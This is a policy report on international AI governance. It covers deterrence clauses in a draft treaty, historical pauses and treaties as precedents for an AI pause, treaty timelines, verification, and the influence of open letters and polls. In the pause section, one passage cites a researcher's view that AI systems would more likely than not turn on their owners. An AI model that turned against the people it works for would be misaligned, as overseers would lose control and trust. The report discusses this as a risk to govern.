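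Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty would protect nobody if outsiders could safely ignore it. Their case for deterrence is that a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it may not fear the technology, but will still fear an air strike. Similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues prefer to write them down, so that governments know what would provoke an attack and the rules can limit abuse.

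A strike to enforce the treaty could start a war. The proposal calls such actions "escalatory" and reserves them for a last resort. Members may agree not to treat a strike as aggression, but that agreement would not bind a state outside the treaty. The proposal's draft treaty appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments would reject the claim of self-defence.

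The precedents are not reassuring either. The paper cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacks can also push a programme into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear weapons effort.

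Mistakes are a further danger, because real violations should be rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 suspicious sites house projects to build superintelligence, and that spies judge each site correctly 90% of the time. They would flag 9 of the real projects and 99 harmless sites, so only about 8% of the flagged sites would be violations. An inspection can correct such an error with little harm, but a missile strike can't, and states outside the treaty have not agreed to admit inspectors.

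Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could accept even a serious risk of war to prevent it. But governments that put the danger at a few per cent would have good reason to refuse that risk, and a treaty needs their support. MIRI's draft might attract more of them if it left the article out. Even without it, the United States and China would have the same missiles and cyberweapons, and any state considering a secret project would know that.

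## Does a pause lead to a treaty or take its place?

Governments would need years to negotiate a treaty with inspectors and penalties, whereas a company can stop training in a day. Supporters of an early pause hope it would keep AI from becoming more dangerous during the negotiations, show a suspicious rival that the other side was serious, and let engineers test their monitoring equipment on a pause already under way.

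Others fear that a pause would replace a treaty. Voters might conclude that the government had solved the problem, and lose interest. If one side then cheated, or the pause ended without results, opponents could argue that restraint had failed, and a treaty would be harder to propose than before. Governments and scientists have paused dangerous work several times since 1945, and have also negotiated treaties without pausing. These half a dozen cases show what tends to go wrong, though they can't settle the dispute.

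### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, and the public grew alarmed about radioactive fallout. At the end of March 1958, having just finished a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. President Eisenhower did not follow at once. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that he and the British prime minister first arranged for scientists from both blocs to study whether a test ban could work. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. The moratorium and the treaty talks began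 on 31 October, after all three countries had hurried through some last tests.

The moratorium lasted almost three years, although France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In the treaty talks, Washington wanted inspectors on the ground to tell underground tests from earthquakes, while Moscow wanted to agree on the treaty first and the checks later. By the spring of 1960 they had nearly agreed on a ban that left out small underground tests, which a further moratorium would cover. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended that chance of a deal. American generals kept warning that the Soviets would cheat. According to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, one of their arguments was that Moscow could test bombs behind the moon.

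On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Two months later it exploded the largest bomb in history, so it had clearly begun preparing before the moratorium ended. The United States resumed within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

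The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened both governments into trying again. They still could not agree on inspections, so in July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text in ten days. The three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

The moratorium did not prevent a treaty, but it did little to bring one about directly. It had ended nearly two years before the treaty, and a near-war and public fear of fallout did more to change the leaders' minds. The talks that began with the moratorium were more useful, because the two sides learned from them exactly which point they could not settle, and negotiators could then drop that point and finish quickly.

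The fear that a weak measure will replace a strong one fits the 1963 treaty better than the moratorium. Once the tests moved underground, the fallout stopped and so did much of the public pressure for a complete ban. Kennedy had also won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. States did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not taken effect.

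Yet nearly every country obeys the nuclear test ban. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 179 states had ratified the ban by September 2026, Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. A voluntary halt can therefore last for decades. But a nuclear test produces debris or a seismic shock, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that sensors can detect tests from a long distance. A training run leaves no such signal, and a company can sell the resulting model, whereas nobody makes money from a nuclear test.

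### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, biologists called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and seven months later they replaced it with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made those rules conditions of its grants in June 1976. Congress debated laws the following year but passed none, and the institutes relaxed the conditions over the next few years as the feared organisms failed to appear. No treaty followed, and in this case the pause took the place of stronger measures, which was probably the right outcome.

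*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the moratorium as universally observed. As far as anyone knows, that is true of scientists who published their work, but in those same years the Soviet government was setting up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, whose tasks included engineering more dangerous germs. Open science also had advantages that AI lacks. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the researchers knew one another, and they had little money at stake, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Frontier AI companies already have billions in revenue and investors who expect more.

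The US government began a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at its own laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Compliance was easy to check because the agencies read every grant proposal. They exempted about half of the affected projects. An advisory board and a contractor then studied the risks and benefits. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

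This pause led to a rule but not to a treaty. Laboratories abroad could continue throughout, and the US government did not use the time to negotiate with other governments. The rule did not settle the matter at home either, and President Trump ordered another halt to such funding in May 2025. American agencies took 38 months to write a review procedure for about twenty projects, all of which they funded themselves, which is a reason to doubt that a six-month AI pause would produce a regulatory system.

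Neither group of biologists and officials was seeking a treaty, so these cases are weak evidence that a pause gets in the way of one. But they suggest that a pause won't lead to a treaty unless someone starts negotiating one during the pause.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first, destroying existing ones within three months, and negotiating controls afterwards.

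Each side wanted the other to take the risk. The American plan would have left only the United States with bombs during the transition, while the Soviet plan would have required it to give them up on trust. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

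Neither side paused during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and Soviet scientists kept working on theirs. If the United States had stopped testing and producing bombs, its offer might have looked more sincere, but Stalin was determined to have the bomb and would probably have continued anyway.

Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants President Trump and Xi Jinping to propose an AI treaty on this model, and is trying to persuade people close to Trump. Conditions are better in one respect than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Chinese AI developers are perhaps six to twelve months behind, so a joint halt would not leave China helpless. But private companies now own the technology, so a treaty has to restrain them as well as their governments.

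Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, points out two more differences between AI and nuclear weapons in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their owners under present conditions, which a bomb is very unlikely to do. A president also can't use warheads to make himself a dictator at home, but he might be able to use superintelligence. If both governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason to hold back that Truman and Stalin lacked.

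### A treaty without inspectors

In the case of biological weapons, a unilateral stop helped produce a treaty within a few years. Britain proposed a treaty in the summer of 1969, and President Nixon gave up the weapons that November without waiting for other countries. The Soviet Union, which had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, accepted a separate ban in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

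However, the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after defecting that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped, but it could not prove this to the Soviet Union without inspections.

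Nixon also gave up very little, because he had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. An American president who halted frontier AI would be giving up a technology that much of Washington expects to determine the balance of power over the next century. Because that sacrifice would be so much larger, a halt would be a far more convincing signal, but it is also far less likely to happen.

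### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol restricts the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits, and two months later British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Talks on limits began in December 1986, and governments signed the protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989. At first it only required them to halve their use of CFCs, but in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out.

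The American ban on CFC spray cans made the Montreal Protocol more likely. It showed that industry could do without CFCs in spray cans, their largest use, and it made American CFC producers prefer worldwide limits to further rules that applied only to them. AI companies that had to pause under national law might lobby for a treaty for the same reason.

The Montreal Protocol also avoids the vetoes in MIRI's draft AI treaty. If members can't reach consensus, they can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. Independent scientists check compliance by measuring gases in the air, and in 2018 they noticed an unexplained rise in one banned gas. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

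The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails mainly because the financial incentives differ. CFCs earned DuPont, the largest producer, only a few per cent of its revenue, and the company could sell the substitutes. AI companies have no safe superintelligence to sell instead. CFCs also offered no military advantage, and their chemistry did not improve every year, so a limit written in 1987 still meant the same thing in 1990.

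### How long treaties take

The next table counts from the start of formal talks, or from the first full draft, to the day each treaty took effect.

| Treaty | Talks or first draft | Signature | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
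| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | Nearly 5 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Nearly 33 years so far |

The typical successful treaty took about five years. If negotiations on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and took that long, the treaty would take effect around the end of 2031. By then, better algorithms would have made any computation limit in the first draft far too loose. The table also consists mostly of successes, since negotiations that failed, like those over the Baruch Plan, have no end date to count.

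Treaties can still be quick. Once the US and Soviet leaders both wanted the Partial Test Ban Treaty, it took 87 days from the opening of the Moscow talks to entry into force. The delay came from their earlier disagreement. Requiring few ratifications also helps, since the wait for countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol was longer than the negotiations over its text. An AI treaty that needed only two ratifications could avoid most of that wait, though the US Senate would still have to vote.

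A six-month pause could therefore cover the last stage of a negotiation but not a whole one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of nuclear comparisons often argue that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. This speed makes a pause more useful, because only a pause would keep AI from changing during the talks. It also means the pause would have to last for years, unless diplomats had done most of their work before it began.

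### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause before it has a deal, partly to "signal seriousness to China", as Lifland puts it. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow Chinese development.

In July 2026, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing the deal it prefers. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while existing ones keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier developers publish their algorithms, but not their models' weights. The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they stop again when AI matches the best human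 experts, and use it to work on alignment until about 2040.

This order assumes that China would treat an American halt as sincere and would not use it to catch up. The test moratorium offers some support, since the Soviet announcement of March 1958 led to a joint halt with the United States within seven months. But the Soviet Union had just completed its tests and could resume whenever it liked. Kokotajlo argues more convincingly that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. The spray-can ban is a fair precedent for his current view that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

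*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could pause alone before a follower caught up. In its model, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. It loses that source when the leader stops, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The pausing country would have that year to reach a deal, half the time the Montreal Protocol took. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

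The plan also assumes that the American government could tell slow talks from failed ones and would restart when the talks failed. The test-ban talks looked hopeless for most of five years before they succeeded in ten days.

### Why a pause can run out

A joint pause weakens with time even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example, chips double every six months while models stay frozen, so a country that secretly resumed training could reach the old frontier faster the longer the pause had lasted. The time a follower would need falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. This leaves the other side less time to respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. Eventually, for one of the countries, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

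| Assumption in Gan's example | How long a voluntary pause remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never is |

Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on assumed payoffs. But the second pause in Plan A is meant to last five years, almost twice the longest time in the table. Limits on chip production, as in MIRI's draft, would lengthen these times. The AI Futures Project wants to keep building chips instead, partly so that developers have enough computing power to use safer but less efficient training methods. To prevent that computing power from being used in a race if the deal collapses, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each would destroy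 its centres rather than let the other seize them. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to put its most valuable machines next to its rival.

The group doesn't expect any deal to be permanent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading seriously within ten years. That is nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) offers two precedents. The American and Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms lasted decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

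*Five counterintuitive insights* also presents the most serious version of the worry about a premature pause. A halt that comes too early or is badly run may use up political will and the American lead, and leave more computing power in the world when racing resumes. Safety researchers could also spend years studying a kind of AI that nobody builds. Even so, the author puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% with a well-run version of Plan A. These are one person's guesses, but the author takes the danger of a bad pause seriously and would still choose one over no pause.

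### Building the checks first

Anthropic's promise to pause depends on checks that do not exist yet. In June, its in-house research institute said it would help build the systems that a credible pause needs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government run its own project to develop such systems, because rivals will struggle to design or sustain an agreement they can't verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests running pilots, then inviting the best hackers to attack the equipment, and only then manufacturing it. It found little such research under way in early 2025 and identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading type of hardware.

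*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that good verification can prompt an agreement. Eisenhower's offer in August 1958 supports this, since he made it the day after the scientists reported that a test ban could be monitored. None of the 170 monitoring posts had been built, so a credible finding that monitoring was possible was enough to start a pause, though not to conclude a treaty. The talks later stalled, partly because new American data wrongly suggested that underground tests were much harder to identify than the scientists had thought.

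Putting verification first assumes that there is time to develop it. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment for Plan A to take one to two years, and other estimates for secure chips are longer. If Amodei is right that a much more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within six to twelve months, it may appear before verification is in place. The approach also assumes that companies and governments will eventually accept the equipment as good enough, but a developer that doesn't want to stop can always ask for one more test. In 1946 the United States insisted on working controls before it gave anything up, and the arms race began while the diplomats argued. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, shows the danger of having no checks at all.

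Carlsmith calls the preparation "building the brakes", and wants the option of stopping even if nobody uses it. He also worries that badly executed restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. That is a good reason to start on the equipment now, since the work neither requires a halt nor commits anyone to one. It is a weaker reason to keep training at full speed in the meantime, because a national pause doesn't have to wait for equipment that two hostile governments would trust.

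The two camps overlap, since Plan A needs inspectors soon after the initial stop, and most supporters of verification want to use it for a slowdown. They differ mainly over whether it is worse to stop before anyone can verify compliance or to wait for verification until it is too late to stop. Kokotajlo's group gives its own Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

A pause is more likely to lead to a treaty if it creates an institution that outlasts it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what success would end the restrictions; they mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits on training and a new organisation, founded at the start, to set the conditions for safe development when the period ends. Members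 could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. MIRI's twelve-month notice period would keep members in longer, but a government that isn't sure about the danger is more likely to sign an agreement it can leave in four.

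## How open letters change the policy debate

No government will sign a short-term or long-term agreement on AI until it takes the danger seriously, and campaigners have often used open letters to persuade governments that the danger is real. These letters can change what people discuss, what they feel safe saying and what politicians dare to propose, even though the letters are not binding. Most signatories give up nothing by signing, and recipients can ignore the letters, as the AI laboratories did in 2023.

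### How a letter can matter without legal force

A letter can put a subject on the public agenda. During the 1968 American election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared their answers with news coverage. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Editors might have been following their readers, so in 1982 Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder reported experiments with edited newscasts. In most cases, people who saw extra stories about a problem came to consider it more important.

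In a study published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on chosen subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the extra Twitter posts on each subject amounted to about 63% of a normal day's volume. An open letter that reaches front pages around the world could plausibly prompt more discussion.

Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed the research in 2006 and found that media coverage influences speeches and parliamentary questions more readily than laws and budgets. If that holds for AI, a successful open letter will produce hearings, but those will be weak evidence that a law is coming.

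Letters can also make a view respectable. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said in its preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The nonprofit wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared this concern, meaning that everyone would know it, know that the others knew it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

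A model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows why an open letter can matter. Suppose ten engineers are worried about their company's work. The first will speak up regardless, the second will if one colleague already has, the third needs two colleagues, and so on to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second engineer also needs two colleagues, only the first speaks, although the group's opinions have barely changed. An organiser can solve this by collecting names privately and publishing them together, because each engineer then knows that nine others will sign.

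Some experimental evidence supports this effect. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in their Riyadh sample privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. After the researchers told some of the men the true figure, about 32% of that group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. However, a husband can act on this information alone, while an AI company that learns its rivals are worried still doesn't know whether they will stop.

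Finally, a letter can make it politically safer for officials to act. A reader of Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who sometimes talks to policymakers, commented that policymakers know they can't judge which AI issues matter, so public signals from credible people let them take a wider range of actions. Congressman Josh Gottheimer used the July statement this way in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), where he cited the warnings of "the people building them" and called for mandatory rules, which the signatories had not requested.

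### What scientists' petitions have achieved

The best-known letter from a scientist to a government was a private one that Albert Einstein alone signed in August 1939. Mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, it warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. In 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues on the bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the weapon on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Truman almost certainly never saw the petition. Szilard knew far more about the bomb by then, but he was now trying to restrain a project that the government already wanted.

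The chemist Linus Pauling had more success with a public petition. In January 1958, he gave the United Nations an appeal to end nuclear tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The test moratorium began that October. The petition probably strengthened public pressure, but people were already frightened of fallout, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons for stopping. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling over the petition in 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures, but he refused to give them.

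Petitions can also cancel each other out. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in 2017 on about 2,000 Americans, using a petition that claims more than 31,000 science graduates reject the evidence for dangerous man-made warming. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing warming raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when they also saw the petition. AI researchers agree far less than climate scientists do, so opponents can easily organise a rival letter.

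Scientists who campaign may lose credibility, though the risk seems small. In a 2017 experiment with 1,235 Americans, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each person one of several posts from a fictional climate scientist. His credibility fell noticeably only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he urged limits on emissions from coal plants. Specific demands therefore don't always harm credibility, and the public's opinion of the policy may matter more.

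### How the AI letters changed

The 2023 pause letter had famous signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but none of the heads of the leading laboratories signed it. Two months later, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They could sign without promising anything, because the statement called reducing the risk a global priority but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

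That October, before the first international AI safety summit, another group called for a treaty. Bengio signed again, alongside the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable bans by the end of 2026. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban with no end date.

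| Date | Letter | Demand | Signatories | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training above GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810, including AI researchers and technology executives | AI laboratories, then governments |
| May 2023 | Extinction-risk statement | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Leading AI scientists and the heads of three major laboratories | Nobody in particular |
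| October 2023 | Treaty letter | Negotiate and ratify an AI treaty | Bengio, Yi Zeng and other AI and policy experts | Governments worldwide |
| September 2025 | Red-lines call | Agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | Governments worldwide |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015, including scientists, religious leaders and celebrities | Nobody in particular |
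| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Help develop the means to slow automated AI research | 1,134 employees of AI companies at publication, more than 1,300 within a week | The US government |

Campaigners outside the companies moved from demanding a six-month pause to demanding an open-ended ban, while company leaders and staff mostly supported milder requests. The coalition for a ban was also politically broader. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Neither can stop a training run, but politicians of either party can find an ally on the list.

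The red-lines call is a partial exception to this pattern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and so did PauseAI, which wants his company to stop training its best models. Both could sign because the organisers endorsed no specific prohibition and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Its Chinese supporters included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI developer Z.ai. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement it called for.

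### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* has two paragraphs of argument and one request. It begins by explaining that AI could greatly improve the future but might not, and that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, so there is a real risk that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

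The signatories then argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They left open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down.

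Some coverage left out this distinction. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI's pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, instead quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees and said "they don’t want a pause".

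A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on the day of publication shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously even though senior executives had signed, so the view was not yet entirely safe to express. Anonymous signatures also do less to create common knowledge, because colleagues can't tell who agrees with them.

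Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, so the DeepMind figure is probably too high. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign. The list included Pachocki, Amodei and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, whereas no leader at Meta had signed the extinction statement when it was published in 2023. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

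OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its research on self-improving AI pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future" if progress became too fast, and offered to help the government prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement was therefore not simply a revolt by employees. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it too.

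According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta had joined Nvidia four days earlier in a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can consistently support both letters, but open release makes pacing harder because nobody can recall a released model.

### What its critics objected to

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, went through the statement clause by clause and found it too mild. He compared its opening to an announcement by engineers that a bridge could greatly improve commutes, when experts disagree only about how likely it is to collapse. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a politician could take it to mean more hacking incidents while a signatory could have human extinction in mind. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

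Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it. He called the text close to the strongest that so many important people would sign, and thought many of them would not have signed if it had said "stop". The signatories' published comments support him. Among those from OpenAI, Vie McCoy opposed a halt, Leo Gao wanted to "slow down the race", and Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. At least one of them would not have signed a more precise demand. The disagreement will return when a government asks what the tools are for.

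Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, noted that the statement did not specify how to slow AI down or give lawmakers conclusive evidence of the danger. The AI Daily Brief listed other common complaints, including that the companies wanted rules to keep out competitors, were naive about China, and could stop the work themselves. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the statement, answered that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That is plausible, but employees can be sincere while their employer benefits from the publicity.

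### What the 2023 letter changed

Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute listed what had followed. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls showed widespread concern. A year after the letter's publication, Aguirre added President Biden's executive order on AI and a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park.

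That sequence does not show that the letter caused any of these events. ChatGPT had already reached millions of people and GPT-4 had just come out, so legislators would have had questions about AI anyway. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and member states had agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI in December 2022. The institute had also lobbied directly on that law. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had given the president more to worry about.

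There is better evidence of a smaller effect. The letter gave politicians a subject to discuss, but they did not adopt its demand, as research on agenda-setting would predict. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI law wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist claims but shared its core message, and they called for a world summit on AI. At a Senate hearing the next month, senators discussed the proposed pause with Altman, but Senator Cory Booker remarked that nobody was pausing.

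The one-sentence extinction statement also reached the European Parliament, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in September 2023. A politician can repeat a sentence much more easily than a list of shared safety protocols, especially when the sentence requires no particular action.

Even official responses did not always last. Biden's order required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

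Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. Many who replied did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction, and a significant number were more concerned about how fast companies were competing. Bengio had said publicly that six months would not be enough but that "we have to raise the flag" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). Many of the signatories therefore wanted attention more than a pause, and by that standard the letter did quite well.

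### What polls can show

The polls of American adults in the next table come from the Pew Research Center, the pollster Ipsos for Reuters, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities and the Future of Life Institute.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, December 2022 | About 11,000 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 38% more concerned |
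| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | About 2,400 | Would you support a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% agree, 22% disagree |
| Pew, August 2023 | About 11,000 | As in December 2022 | 52% more concerned |
| Pew, June 2025 | About 5,000 | As in December 2022 | 50% more concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | About 2,000 | Should developers wait to build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable? | 64% agree |

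Pew's repeated question is the most useful for judging the letters' effect. Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI released GPT-4, and both the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. The polls can't separate the effects of these events. Concern then stayed level for two years, so Pew's polls show no lasting effect from the treaty letter of October 2023.

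The wording of a poll also affects how much support it finds for a pause. In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, then asked for their opinion. Support ranged from 58% to 61% across several versions of the question, somewhat higher than Rethink Priorities found with more neutral wording. Mentioning prominent supporters may therefore persuade a few people, but many already liked the idea.

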